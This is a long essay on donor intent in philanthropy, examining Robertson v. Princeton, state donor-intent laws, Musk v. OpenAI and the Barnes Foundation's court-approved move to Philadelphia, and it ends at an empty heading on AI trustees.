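Both sides could find statistics to support them. *Tiger's Intent* reports that of the school's master's graduates from 1973 to 2006 who took jobs on leaving, 14 per cent went into federal work in international affairs, 11 per cent into other federal work, and 17 per cent into state, local or foreign governments. So 42 per cent entered government, but only 14 per cent entered the kind of work that the Robertsons had singled out. Salmon uses a lower federal figure of 18 per cent, which Wooster traces to a 2001 profile of all the school's working alumni. That profile would miss people who had already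 left federal work.

In 2002 the Robertsons' son William, his two sisters and a relative by marriage sued to stop Princeton's own investment company from managing the endowment, which then exceeded $500 million. They later broadened the suit to accuse the university of misspending the money. Their lawyers found records showing that the foundation had paid $13 million in 1991 towards construction that included a building partly used by sociologists. They also found that a 1993 review led by Paul Volcker, the former head of the Federal Reserve, had judged some of the spending "hard to relate to the mission" of the school.

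Princeton replied that William had sat on the board since 1974 and had never voted against a decision before he sued. He said the university had kept information from him, and at least one document supports him. In 2002 a Princeton official warned that the foundation was spending $750,000 on tuition for courses outside the school, that this would "greatly upset" the family, and that the university should tell them quickly. The university did not tell them, and later admitted that this was "inappropriate".

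The largest accusations are less certain. A PricewaterhouseCoopers accountant hired by the Robertsons concluded that Princeton had improperly diverted $207 million of the $330 million the foundation spent between 1996 and 2003. Princeton answered that it had undercharged the foundation by $235 million over the years. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* presents the accountant's work as proof that Princeton misused more than $100 million, but doesn't mention who paid for the work. No court tested either side's total.

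In October 2007, Judge Neil Shuster ruled partly for each side. Princeton University's *Selected excerpts posted from preliminary rulings* (2007) quotes his rulings that the foundation's money could go only to Princeton and that the trustees could spend investment gains and hire the university's investment company. But he also held that Princeton owed the foundation loyalty and candour, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson case cleared for trial*. The Daily Princetonian's *Princeton scores small wins with summary judgments* (2007) reports that he found one payment, $62,500 for a psychology professor, fell outside the foundation's purpose, though Princeton had already repaid it. He did not rule out Princeton losing the entire endowment.

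The parties settled in December 2008, a month before the trial. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Bitter End* (2009) gives the terms:

- The Robertson Foundation would dissolve, and Princeton would keep most of its money in a fund under the university's sole control.
- Princeton would pay $50 million, plus interest, between 2012 and 2018 to a new family foundation that would prepare students for government service.
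- Princeton would repay $40 million in legal fees to the Banbury Fund, a Robertson family foundation that had financed the lawsuit.

The endowment had been worth more than $900 million in June 2008 and fell to about $700 million in the market crash. The family's new foundation therefore received between 5 and 7 per cent of the endowment. The two sides had spent about $80 million on lawyers, more than the new foundation received for training public servants. According to Princeton University's *Princeton U. Expounds on Lawsuit's Lessons* (2009), the lawsuit had also reduced the charitable Banbury Fund from about $50 million to under $10 million.

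William Robertson called the settlement a warning to nonprofits everywhere, and Princeton said it had protected the gift from people who wanted to divert it. Each claim is partly true. The university kept the control the donors had given it, and the family gained $50 million for the purpose the donors had emphasised. That money could go to other universities, including Syracuse and Tufts. This served the Robertsons' aim but departed from their choice of Princeton. The settlement left no judgment on how closely a university must follow such a gift, so other donors learned mainly that suing could cost about $40 million.

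### The tools donors use

The Robertsons had several of the protections that advisers recommend: a written purpose, family trustees and heirs willing to sue. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The Promise of Donor Intent in a Brave New Frontier for Philanthropy* recommends similar measures and admits that there is "no firm legal barrier" to serious drift.

A purpose clause works best when it lists what the foundation must not fund as well as what it should, and when changing it requires a large majority of the board. But trustees may still interpret the clause loosely or ignore it, as Pew's did. A clause can also fail because its backup plan depends on the same institution. Carol Bratton, an administrative assistant at Hardin-Simmons University in Texas, saved for years to endow a $10,000 scholarship in memory of her husband. The agreement let the dean of the seminary use the money for other seminary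 students if the degree supported by the scholarship ended, but in 2020 the university closed the whole seminary.

To prevent loose interpretation, Philanthropy Roundtable suggests that founders require trustees and staff to share their values and sign a statement of commitment. However, founders can vet only the first trustees, who then choose their successors. At the Winthrop Rockefeller Foundation in Arkansas, four trustees, including the founder's daughter-in-law, have sued six newer board members and a former president. The Roundtable's *Donor Intent Watch* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to a conflict of interest in the choice of a new president and to a narrowing of the foundation's mission. They say the founder wanted economic, social and racial equity for all Arkansans, and that the new board has shifted its attention to families who work but struggle to pay for necessities.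 A court has twice refused to block the new appointments but has not yet ruled on the merits. The founder's aims were very different from those of Olin or Pew, so progressive donors have reason to worry about drift too.

An outside enforcer, such as another charity with the right to sue, does not depend on the board's goodwill, but it needs money, information and a reason to act. Heirs often have a reason, although it may not be the donor's. When the University of the Arts in Philadelphia closed in 2024, a court divided its $63 million endowment among the 12 institutions that had taken in its students. The family of Dorrance Hamilton, a Campbell Soup heiress who had given $37 million, went to court to have her money sent to the Hamilton Family Charitable Trust instead. They say she preferred private institutions with a narrow mission, and nearly half the endowment was going to Temple University,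 which receives state funding. They may be right about her wishes, but the transfer would also put her money back under the family's control.

The Roundtable regards a spend-down as the strongest protection, since trustees cannot misuse money they have already spent. Olin's trustees succeeded in this sense. But if a foundation spends its last millions endowing a professorship, the university can drift from the donor's intent once the foundation has closed and can no longer object. A closing foundation may also struggle to keep good staff, and its grantees lose a source of income. Spending down does not help a donor such as Stephen Girard, who wanted to keep a school open.

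### The Daniels Fund

The Daniels Fund in Denver, founded by the cable television pioneer Bill Daniels, is the movement's favourite example of a faithful perpetual foundation. It works in Colorado, New Mexico, Utah and Wyoming, and completed its 25th year of grantmaking in 2025.

The Daniels Fund became faithful to its founder's intent partly because of a mistake. In 2002 the Smithsonian's air and space museum asked it to support an educational exhibit of Second World War aircraft. A programme officer refused because the exhibit would feature "instruments of war". Colleagues pointed out that Daniels had flown the same type of aircraft in the war, but the officer would not change the decision. The fund then spent five years building safeguards and created a senior post devoted to Daniels's intent. New staff now learn about his life and decisions, board meetings begin with a reminder of his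 wishes, and employees' performance goals include following them.

The fund's president, Hanna Skandera Grady, wants staff to ask what Daniels would build next rather than copy what he did. She argues that freezing an entrepreneur's foundation in time is "the least faithful thing you can do". Being faithful to what Daniels would presumably want now gives the fund far more freedom than its talk of safeguards suggests, because almost any ambitious project could be something a bold entrepreneur would have built. The fund plans an AI tool that would bring his letters and decisions into grant discussions. This might narrow the range of projects if staff treat those records as a limit on what they may fund, rather than just searching them for support.

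The evidence for the fund's success comes from the fund and the Roundtable, which admires it. The aircraft story does show that staff can drift within a few years of a founder's death, and that a determined board can correct them. But 25 years is an easy test for a perpetual foundation, because people who knew the founder can still object. Skandera Grady says the real test is whether, in 100 years, someone who never met Daniels could decide as he would have.

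### The Donor Intent Protection Acts

Since 2023 the Roundtable has promoted state laws that let donors sue charities. Kansas passed a Donor Intent Protection Act that year, and Kentucky, Georgia and Montana had done so by 2026. The Roundtable said in its 2026 bulletin that campaigns were continuing in other states. A similar proposal in Ohio grew out of the Moritz dispute, but legislators removed it from a larger bill before passing the rest in 2022.

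According to Salmon, the Kansas law lets a donor go to court when a charity breaks restrictions in a written endowment agreement. The donor must file within six years of a violation's discovery. A judge can order a remedy that fits both the agreement and the charity's mission, but the donor cannot collect damages or benefit personally. The other three states may define the right to sue or set the deadline differently.

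These laws address a gap because the Uniform Trust Code lets donors enforce a charitable trust, but many gifts to universities and hospitals are restricted funds held by a corporation, and donors have often struggled to get courts to hear claims over those. The uniform act on institutional funds, which most states have adopted, gives donors no right to enforce their intent, but it does make spending subject to the intent expressed in the gift document. Salmon therefore goes too far in claiming that the act does not require charities to follow a donor's explicit intent.

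The Kansas law covers only gifts to a charity's endowment, so it would not have restrained the trustees of Pew or the Ford Foundation, who were spending their own institution's money. It also excludes oral understandings. Salmon favours letting a donor's representatives sue as well. The right to sue would then survive the donor's death, but heirs might use it to pursue their own interests.

Salmon suggests that the law is already encouraging generosity, and cites a $100 million gift from the Sunderland Foundation to the University of Kansas Cancer Center soon after the law passed. One large gift is not evidence of this, because rich donors gave to Kansas hospitals before 2023 and the foundation might have made the same gift without the law.

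### Musk v. OpenAI

The largest recent test of a donor's right to sue concerned Elon Musk's gifts to OpenAI, which had no endowment agreement. Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit that would develop artificial intelligence for the public's benefit. Musk gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He later sued, claiming that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI had breached it by becoming a profit-making, closed-source business.

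Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers set out the history in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw, January 2026). By 2017 OpenAI's founders believed they would need far more money than donors could provide. In September Musk told the others he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. In November Brockman wrote privately that if they switched to a for-profit form three months later, "then it was a lie". In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns, and moved substantially all its intellectual property and all its employees there. Microsoft began investing that year.

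These records helped Musk, but they did not settle whether a trust existed. The purpose in OpenAI's founding document was to fund the research, development and distribution of AI technology, which is nearly as broad as the Ford Foundation's "public welfare", so Musk had to rely on emails and conversations to show the terms of his donations. The judge had called the question a "toss-up" when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring in March 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025).

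In the January order she let the claim go to trial. OpenAI argued that only the attorney general or someone with a special interest in a charity could sue. She held that a donor has such an interest under the modern approach to California trust law, partly because society benefits from honouring donors' reasonable expectations. She also rejected the argument that Musk had lost his right to sue by giving through intermediaries. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quotes her summary of the two terms he said he had attached to his donations, "that OpenAI be open source and that it would remain a nonprofit". She thought the evidence for these terms was unclear but strong enough for a trial.

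Musk lost because he had sued too late. A nine-person jury reached that verdict on 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The time limit for claiming breach of a charitable trust was three years. Musk said he realised that OpenAI was operating as a business only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft planned to invest $10 billion. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the profit-making subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, both more than five years before Musk filed this federal lawsuit in August 2024.

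Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) stresses that the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose. Musk announced that he would appeal, but according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, he had not filed a notice of appeal by mid-August because the judge had not yet granted his request for a separate final judgment. The rest of the case, mainly about competition law, was continuing alongside mediation.

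Musk would have sued in time under a six-year limit like the one in Kansas, counted from the 2019 announcement. But the Kansas law would not have covered his gifts, because he had no written endowment agreement. He missed the deadline even though he was unusually well placed for a donor, as a founder and former co-chair with plenty of money for lawyers. Donors are likely to miss deadlines when drift happens in small steps, because the first step may give them little to complain about and it may be too late to sue by the last.

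### How often foundations drift

The movement relies mostly on selected cases to support claims such as Salmon's that history "abounds" with disregarded donors. Mayer's figure of 56,658 tax returns from private foundations in 1998 is a rough guide to how many foundations there are, and a few dozen famous disputes cannot show whether 5 per cent of them drift or 80 per cent. Several of the best-known cases, including Robertson and Moritz, are also about universities that mishandled gifts, so they are not evidence of how often a foundation's own trustees depart from its purpose.

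The Roundtable's list of faithful foundations has the same weakness. It includes the Bradley, Templeton and Coors foundations and the Daniels Fund, all chosen because someone judged them faithful. Ryan's collection of court decisions is much larger, but it misses trustees who drift within a broad charter, because they never need to go to court.

The published cases could make drift look more common or rarer than it is. Reporters and lawyers notice a foundation when its heirs are angry and rich, but they overlook one that has done what its founder wanted for 60 years. They also overlook a foundation that drifted after everyone who knew the founder had died, because nobody was left to complain.

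Researchers could get a better estimate by starting with a random sample of foundations whose founders died at least a generation ago. They could compare each foundation's recent grants with its founding documents and the founder's giving, without knowing which foundations had been accused of drift. They would still have to decide how to score a foundation such as Ford, whose charter was much broader than its founders' giving.

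## How the Barnes Foundation was moved against its founder's terms

Albert Barnes left his trustees 39 paragraphs of rules, whereas Henry and Edsel Ford had left theirs one broad phrase. Barnes was a Philadelphia doctor who made his fortune from Argyrol, an antiseptic that protected newborns from blindness. He spent much of it on modern paintings when most American critics despised them, and built a gallery for them in the suburb of Merion. When he died in a car crash in 1951, the collection included 181 Renoirs, 69 Cézannes, 60 Matisses and 44 Picassos. He had ordered that every picture stay where it hung. In 2012, with a court's permission, his trustees moved the collection to a new gallery five miles away in central Philadelphia.

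Barnes's wishes were unusually clear, so most of the argument has been about whether the trustees had to depart from them and whether anyone checked that this was necessary.

### What Barnes wrote

In December 1922, Barnes signed an indenture setting the terms of the trust, and he gave the foundation a $6 million endowment. The foundation is legally a corporation, but Eisenstein explains in *Keeping Charity in Charitable Trust Law* that Pennsylvania's courts have long treated it as a charitable trust. The trustees therefore needed a judge's permission to change its terms.

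The Barnes Foundation's stated purpose was "to promote the advancement of education and the appreciation of the fine arts", and Barnes thought of it as a school. He admired the philosopher John Dewey, who became its first director of education. Goldman's 2005 law review article *Just What the Doctor Ordered?* describes how Barnes had already tried out Dewey's ideas at his factory, where workers stopped for two hours a day to study philosophy and Barnes showed them his paintings. In the gallery, he taught mainly through "ensembles". He hung works from different periods together, and put masterpieces beside students' pictures and objects such as tools, so that pupils could see what they had in common.

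The indenture protected the ensembles and the school with strict rules:

- Every painting had to remain "in exactly the places they are" when Barnes and his wife, Laura, died.
- The trustees could not add to the collection, and could not lend or sell a painting unless it had physically deteriorated.
- They could invest the endowment only in low-yielding government securities.
- They could not put up new buildings on the Merion property or hold receptions, dinners or banquets there.
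- While Barnes or Laura lived, the public could visit on at most two days a week, by admission card. After that the gallery would open on Saturdays from September to June, free of charge, for "plain people" who worked in places such as shops and factories.

Barnes allowed for five trustees and eventually gave Lincoln University, a small, historically black institution in Pennsylvania, the right to nominate four of them. According to Abbinante, Barnes also declared the main articles "unamendable".

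Barnes was less consistent about public access than these rules suggest. He answered many requests to visit with a printed card explaining that the foundation was not a public gallery. Yet Bernard Watson, who chaired the board during the move, quotes a 1923 letter in which Barnes told his lawyer that he meant the gallery to become "a public one after my death". The quotation appears in *The Real Meaning of a Court Battle* (2005), Watson's letter in The Chronicle of Philanthropy defending the move.

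Barnes also specified what should happen if the trust ever became impossible to run. The property was to serve a purpose as close as possible to his own, in connection with an existing institution "in Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, or its suburbs". So he had imagined the collection leaving Merion, but only after the trust had failed.

### The early changes to the terms

According to Eisenstein, the first lawsuit over the foundation's rules came within six months of Barnes's death. Harold Wiegand, an editorial writer at The Philadelphia Inquirer, brought it with the attorney general's consent (Chidsey, 1953, *Wiegand v. The Barnes Foundation*). The trustees were still refusing to admit the public in 1958, when the attorney general sued them. A county judge dismissed the case, but the Pennsylvania Supreme Court revived it two years later.

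In *Commonwealth v. Barnes Foundation*, Justice Michael Musmanno (1960) held that the trustees were disobeying Barnes, who had provided for visitors on "not more than two days in each week". He did not claim that the public's interest overrode the founder's wishes, though his opinion is famous for the remark that a painting's only value is "the pleasure it imparts" to viewers. Taken literally, Barnes's phrase sets a maximum, so a gallery that never opened would comply with it. Musmanno thought this would make a mockery of an indenture in which Barnes had called his gift democratic and forbidden special privileges. He also argued that Barnes had given the foundation two aims by writing "education *and* the appreciation of the fine arts". On that reading, showing pictures to visitors is part of the foundation's purpose.

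The gallery opened to the public two days a week in 1961, and later court orders gradually raised this to three and a half. The trustees of the 1950s had also drifted from Barnes's intent, by being more exclusive than he was.

A new group of trustees took over in about 1990 and asked for larger changes. Judges let them diversify the investments and charge visitors $5. They also allowed some of the paintings to go on an international tour from 1993 to 1995 to pay for repairs that would cost at least $7 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The Barnes Foundation can lend its artwork, court rules* (2023). The tour broke the ban on loans and, for a time, the rule that the paintings stay in place. Courts treated it as a one-time exception, though the trustees later asked for more time. In May 1995 an appeals court let them show selected works elsewhere.

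### How the money ran out

The tour raised about $16 million, but the foundation was nearly out of money four years later. Judge Stanley Ott of the Montgomery County Orphans' Court, which supervised the trust, traced the decline in an opinion that The Art Law Blog's *More on the lack of financial problems at the Barnes* (2012) summarises. The foundation had $9.5 million available for operating expenses at the end of the 1980s and $6.6 million at the end of 1997. The balance fell by nearly two-thirds in 1998, to $2.4 million, and was down to $1.6 million by the end of 1999.

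The tour did not prevent this because the money it raised was for buildings, not for paying guards or teachers. Half paid for renovations, and the other half went into a restricted account for capital improvements, which still held about $4 million when Ott wrote.

Opponents of the move blamed the trustees' lawsuits for the sharp fall in the foundation's funds, and the timing fits. In 1996 the foundation sued its neighbours and Lower Merion Township, which includes Merion, alleging that their restrictions on parking and visitors were racially motivated. Richard Glanton, the president who had overseen this strategy, lost his post in 1998 as the legal bills mounted. But Ott also blamed the township. He found that some neighbours had met the foundation's attempts to admit more visitors with "hostility, bordering on hysteria", and that local rules had put a "stranglehold" on admissions.

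Watson blamed Barnes's own terms. Because of the investment clause, the endowment missed almost all the growth in share prices between the 1950s and the 1990s. Goldman puts the original $6 million at about $70 million in 2002 dollars, so most of its buying power had gone before Glanton's board hired any lawyers. The ban on social functions made it hard to court donors. Watson calculated that admission fees, even at $10 a head with the maximum of 1,200 visitors a week, would cover only about 12 per cent of a bare-bones budget.

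He argued that the foundation would have been seriously underfunded even if it had saved every dollar it spent on lawyers. A 5 per cent return on even the full $9.5 million would have been only $475,000 a year, less than half the yearly deficit that opponents of the move later thought realistic. The lawsuits hastened the crisis, but following the investment clause had made it likely. An AI steward that followed the clause to the letter would have kept buying government bonds while the endowment shrank.

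### The $150 million offer

On 24 September 2002 the trustees petitioned the court to rewrite the foundation's terms. The Pew Charitable Trusts and the Lenfest Foundation, two Philadelphia philanthropies, had committed $80 million and offered to help raise the total to $150 million. The Annenberg Foundation later joined them. Goldman values the whole offer at more than $150 million.

Eisenstein lists the conditions. The main collection had to move to central Philadelphia, near the city's other museums. The board had to grow from five trustees to fifteen. Lincoln University would still nominate only four, so its share would fall from 80 to 27 per cent. The new gallery had to be free of the limits on visiting and social events, and the trustees had to be able to amend the bylaws without petitioning a judge.

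Lincoln University objected to losing control of the foundation. It withdrew its objection after Governor Edward Rendell negotiated a compromise and promised it more state funding, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Judge backs move by Barnes Gallery* (2004) reports. That left three of the foundation's art students to oppose the move in court.

The trustees relied mainly on deviation, a court's power to change how a trust operates while keeping its purpose. Pennsylvania followed the rule in an older restatement of trust law, which required trustees to show that obeying a term would "defeat or substantially impair" the trust's purposes because of circumstances the founder had not anticipated. As a fallback, the trustees asked Ott to adopt a newer restatement's rule, which required only that a change to an administrative term "further the purposes of the trust". The second test is much easier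 to pass. Almost any well-funded gallery in a city centre would further the appreciation of art, but it is harder to prove that staying in Merion would defeat that purpose.

### The January 2004 opinion

On 29 January 2004, Ott gave the trustees only part of what they wanted. He approved the larger board, finding that the number of trustees was an administrative matter, that Barnes could not have foreseen the need for more, and that the change was necessary to protect the foundation's purpose.

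Ott called the move "far more complex", though he accepted that the finances had reached a critical point. Pew, Lenfest and Annenberg had already given $3.1 million to cover immediate costs, and the foundation could not have kept operating without it. Deloitte and Touche had projected a deficit under each of the three plans it examined, including one that left classes and visiting hours unchanged. But the trustees had not shown "clearly and convincingly" that they needed to move, and Ott wanted proof that moving was "the least drastic deviation" that would make the foundation secure.

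He therefore ordered the trustees to find out whether they could raise at least $50 million by selling Ker-Feal, Barnes's unused country estate in Chester County, or art that did not hang in the gallery. These sales would have left the gallery and its ensembles untouched. He also asked for a business plan for the new site.

Judge Ott criticized the attorney general's office most harshly. Its job was to represent the public, but its lawyers had declared their full support for the petition before the hearings and then sat beside the foundation's lawyers, "cheering on its witnesses". Ott called this an abdication of responsibility. Only the attorney general had the authority to demand information about alternatives to the move, so Ott had to ask about the money himself.

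### What sales could have raised

At the second set of hearings, held over six days in September 2004, the students argued that the foundation could sell enough to stay in Merion. Zaller, a critic of the move, presents their case in *Latest ruling on the Barnes move (Part 1)*, a fierce attack on Ott. The trustees had claimed a yearly deficit of $2.1 million, but an examination of the books found it was between $1.0 million and $1.2 million. The students' lawyers reasoned that an endowment of $20 million to $25 million would be enough, since a 5 per cent return would produce between $1.0 million and $1.25 million a year.

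They thought the foundation could raise that much by selling assets the indenture did not protect. Goldman values Ker-Feal at $16 million, so the foundation would have needed another $4 million to $9 million from selling art in storage.

Ott disagreed, ruling on 13 December that "this amount would not halt the foundation's downward financial spiral". Watson reported the same conclusion, that no combination of land and art sales could raise more than a fraction of the money needed.

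The two sides disagreed mainly about how much the foundation needed, and less about what buyers would pay. Sales worth $25 million would have met the students' target but raised only half of the $50 million that Ott had mentioned in January. Zaller points out that $50 million matched the permanent endowment Pew had offered. That amount would also have covered the trustees' original estimate of the deficit, but if the true deficit was half as large, the foundation needed much less.

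Still, Ott had reasons to want a margin. The foundation had already spent most of its operating money and could no longer rely on proceeds from the tour. An endowment that only just covered the deficit would have left nothing for a new roof or another lawsuit. Zaller also claims that the foundation's tax forms showed a deficit of just $15,000 in 2003, but the funders who wanted the move were then helping to pay the bills, and their grants may have covered most of the shortfall.

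The Philadelphia plan was also expensive. It involved three sites: the new gallery, the old one in Merion as an archive and centre for horticulture, and Ker-Feal as a living museum. Zaller puts the plan's expected annual shortfall at $4.5 million in the best case, more than twice the deficit that supposedly made staying in Merion impossible. A 5 per cent return on Pew's $50 million would have covered $2.5 million, and fundraisers would have had to raise the rest every year.

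Ott approved the three-site plan despite "doubts" about its viability. He held that the trustees had now proved their need, and that the plan was "the least drastic modification necessary to preserve the organization". He worried that donations might fall once the excitement faded. He also remembered the foundation's earlier promises never to try to move the gallery, and wrote that "nothing could surprise us".

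In a supplemental decree on 22 December, he granted everything else the trustees had asked for. They could hold fundraising events, choose their own opening hours, exhibit art that Barnes had never owned, and sell any art that did not hang in the gallery. The trustees therefore had permission both to move and to make some of the sales the students had proposed.

### Whether the court tested the case for moving

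Goldman wanted the Barnes to move, and admits that the new gallery would be an eighth of a mile from his flat. He nevertheless argues that Pennsylvania's courts apply the doctrine of deviation far more loosely than the written law allows, and that their practice is much closer to the newer rule, which the state had not adopted.

He thinks one cause is that nobody argues the other side. Trustees claim to speak for the founder, so a judge may assume the founder would have agreed with them, even when they never met him and have plans of their own. Few outsiders have standing to sue. In the Barnes case the students took part only as "friends of the court", so they could advise the judge but not appeal or demand documents from the foundation. The foundation spent at least $1.5 million on the case, about fifty times the $30,000 the students and their lawyers spent. Zaller adds that an earlier judge,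 Louis Stefan, had given students full standing to oppose the 1990s tour.

This criticism is difficult to answer. Ott himself complained in January that he was not getting a balanced account. He pressed the trustees for figures over the following months, but a judge's questions are a poor substitute for an opponent who can search the foundation's files and call rival accountants. Such an opponent could have tested the disputed deficit, which determined how large an endowment the foundation needed.

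Goldman also finds the idea of "necessity" odd. If the funders had offered their money without conditions, the trustees would probably not have asked to move, and a court would almost certainly have refused them if they had. The move became necessary because people with $150 million wanted it. On this reasoning, any donor with enough money could buy a change in a poor foundation's terms. However, Ott could not order Pew to support a gallery in Merion, and the only large gift on offer came with conditions.

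Critics reply that the trustees gave up on Merion too early. The arts journalist Lee Rosenbaum, writing in ArtsJournal (2008), complained that the trustees did not enlarge the board after January 2004, although Ott had let them do so at once and new members might have brought in money. She believed they could have raised what they needed to stay. Watson said that experienced leaders had tried for several years to find major donors for Merion and failed. Both may be right. Donors had little reason to support the old gallery once they knew the trustees hoped to leave it, so the fundraising failures before 2002 matter most.

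Ott did not know about some of the public money. In 2006, the Los Angeles Times' *What the court didn't know* revealed that Pennsylvania's capital budget for 2001–02 contained two items for the Barnes, both listed under Philadelphia projects: $7 million to restore and improve the site, and $100 million to design and build a museum for the collection. Legislators had added the second item on 8 October 2002, two weeks after the trustees filed their petition. When a neighbour of the gallery wrote to Ott about one of the items, he replied that it was the first he had heard of it.

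The $100 million would not have kept the gallery in Merion, because it was for a new building. Such items also authorise spending without guaranteeing that the state will release the money. Rendell announced a grant of $25 million in 2006. If Ott had known about the $100 million item, he might have worried less about whether the trustees could afford a building in Philadelphia. But he might also have asked why legislators were budgeting for a new museum before he had decided whether the collection could move, and whether the state would spend a smaller sum on repairing the old one. The attorney general's support for the move would also have looked more troubling, since the office was supposed to be protecting the trust while the rest of the government was planning a building that depended on Ott's approval of the move.

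### Whether Merion was part of the purpose

Even under the older rule, a court may let trustees move an institution against the founder's instructions, unless the location was "an essential part of the testator's purpose". Barnes had chosen Merion deliberately. He named Lower Merion in the foundation's statement of purpose, tied the gallery to an arboretum that nobody could move, and banned new buildings.

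Goldman finds some evidence that Barnes might have accepted a move. Barnes banned many things but did not expressly forbid moving the collection, and he mentioned Philadelphia in his plan for the trust's failure. Both points are rather weak. Barnes had ordered every painting to stay in exactly its place, so he had little reason to add a separate ban on moving the collection. The clause about Philadelphia applied only if the trust became impossible to run, and nobody claimed that it had.

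The trustees had a better argument about the ensembles. They proposed no change to the rule that the paintings stay in place, which they read to mean their places relative to one another. A trustee, Steven Harmelin, told Ott that the works would hang "in the exact same ensembles". If the arrangements mattered because Barnes taught with them, the trustees could keep what was essential at a new site. *The case for moving the Barnes*, a supporter's article in Broad Street Review, made this argument and held that Ott had secured the essence of the trust instead of violating it.

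The move broke the letter of the indenture but arguably served its purpose. Still, Barnes seems unlikely to have welcomed it. He fought Philadelphia's cultural establishment for most of his life and repeatedly refused to lend works to the Philadelphia Museum of Art. The people who rescued his foundation came from that establishment and put his collection on the same avenue as the museum. He might have preferred selling a few Renoirs to moving the collection. Ott did not need to decide whether Barnes would have approved, but Goldman thinks he should have looked more closely at what Barnes had said and done.

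Goldman cites two earlier Pennsylvania cases in which judges had looked for a compromise. The collector John Johnson left his pictures to Philadelphia to be shown in his house, and in 1958 a court let the city move them to the Philadelphia Museum of Art. In 1973 the state's Supreme Court refused to close a small museum created by a man named Hermann, although the public ignored it and a lower court thought the art did not deserve a building. The trustees had money for a new building, so the collection could be kept together elsewhere. Goldman argues that Ott could have found a middle course between refusing the petition and granting it in full. But his precedents also show that Pennsylvania judges had for decades been letting collections leave their founders' houses.

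Eisenstein, writing before the ruling, objected to deciding the case by Barnes's intentions. She thought the public would clearly gain from longer opening hours, better security and a site tourists could reach, and that judges should be free to say so. In her view, the public is entitled to more say in how charities operate because they receive tax exemptions and may last for ever. Under existing law, a judge persuaded by the public benefit still had to present the result as carrying out Barnes's intentions. Her approach would be more candid, but founders would have much less reason to trust courts to respect a purpose the public dislikes.

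### The attempts to reopen the case

In 2005, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court dismissed the only appeal against Ott's ruling. According to Justice Saylor, the case depended on whether the appeal had been filed in time, so the court never examined the reasons for the move.

In 2008 Montgomery County and a citizens' group, the Friends of the Barnes Foundation, asked Ott for new hearings. Their lawyers told him that new proposals would give the foundation the money to stay in Merion, according to the Associated Press' *Opponents try to block Barnes move*. In May he refused because neither had standing (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Judge again rejects foes of Barnes move*, 2008). In ArtsJournal, Rosenbaum described a "Catch 22" in which the attorney general's failure to represent the public was a strong reason to let someone else do so, but the county had not felt able to attack another arm of government.

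The Friends tried again in February 2011, when the new gallery was already under construction. They argued that interviews in the 2009 documentary *The Art of the Steal* showed that former attorney general Mike Fisher had failed to protect Barnes's will. Richard Feudale, a Pennsylvania lawyer who had written a book about the dispute, filed a separate petition. Center for Art Law's *The Friends of the Barnes a last ditch effort denied* reports that Ott rejected both petitions on 6 October for lack of standing. He later ordered the opponents to pay some of the foundation's legal fees, including $15,000 from Feudale.

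Feudale appealed, arguing in part that the state had encouraged a breach of trust by funding the move. In 2013 an appeals court agreed that he had no standing, so it did not consider this argument, according to Midpage's summary of *In re Barnes Foundation* (2013). The court canceled his $15,000 penalty because his petition had not been wholly frivolous. No court has ruled on whether the budget items should have changed the outcome.

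In 2012, just after the new gallery opened, former director Kimberly Camp wrote that the foundation had not been bankrupt when it petitioned to move. Opponents treated this as a confession, since Camp had signed a declaration in 2002 that predicted deficits of more than $2 million a year. But the two statements are compatible, because a foundation can be solvent while it is running out of cash. Ott had also recorded in January 2004 that the board considered bankruptcy and rejected it. Art Law Report (2012) observed that even if the Friends were right about Camp, they would still lack standing.

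### The Barnes in Philadelphia

The new gallery opened in May 2012. By December 2019 it had received close to two million visitors, according to Rustow (2019), in *What has Been Lost at the Barnes*. That is roughly 250,000 a year, about four times the 60,000 who used to visit Merion and well above the 200,000 that the trustees had forecast. (Rustow gives a limit of 500 visitors a week for Merion, but the figure of 60,000 fits better with the limit of 1,200 that Watson cited.)

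The finances also turned out better than Ott had feared. In 1999 the foundation had $1.6 million for operating costs. Twenty years later it had a $150 million building and what Rustow calls a healthy endowment. Corporate and charity events, which Barnes had banned in Merion, had become profitable, so part of the foundation's new financial security comes from breaking one of his rules.

The effect on teaching is less clear. Watson had promised that the move would strengthen the educational programme, and Rustow reports that the new classrooms had brought in hundreds of students. This is hard to compare with enrolment at Merion, because when judges asked in 1960 how many pupils the foundation had, its lawyer would say only that the school was "full". Even if "hundreds" meant 999, there would be only one student for every 2,000 visitors. The foundation has kept the classes that Barnes wanted,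 alongside a busy museum with dozens of temporary exhibitions. His "plain people" now have a much better chance of seeing the paintings, though Barnes disliked visitors who merely walked through a gallery.

In July 2023 the Orphans' Court relaxed the rule that the trustees had relied on to justify the move. The court let the foundation lend some of its works to other cultural institutions and temporarily move works within its building for exhibitions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *What you need to know about changes to the Barnes Foundation* (2023). Lending is normal for a museum and brings loans in return. But the trustees had argued in 2004 that the ensembles mattered more than their location, and lending a painting leaves a gap in its ensemble.

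The loan decree attracted much less attention than the move. The foundation seems to have pursued it quietly, and no opponent took part in the case. Feudale asked for standing again, and the court refused. On 26 March 2024, the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania issued a one-sentence order refusing to hear an appeal he had brought in the Barnes litigation (*In Re*, 2024).

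## AI trustees: what is proposed and whether they would stay faithful

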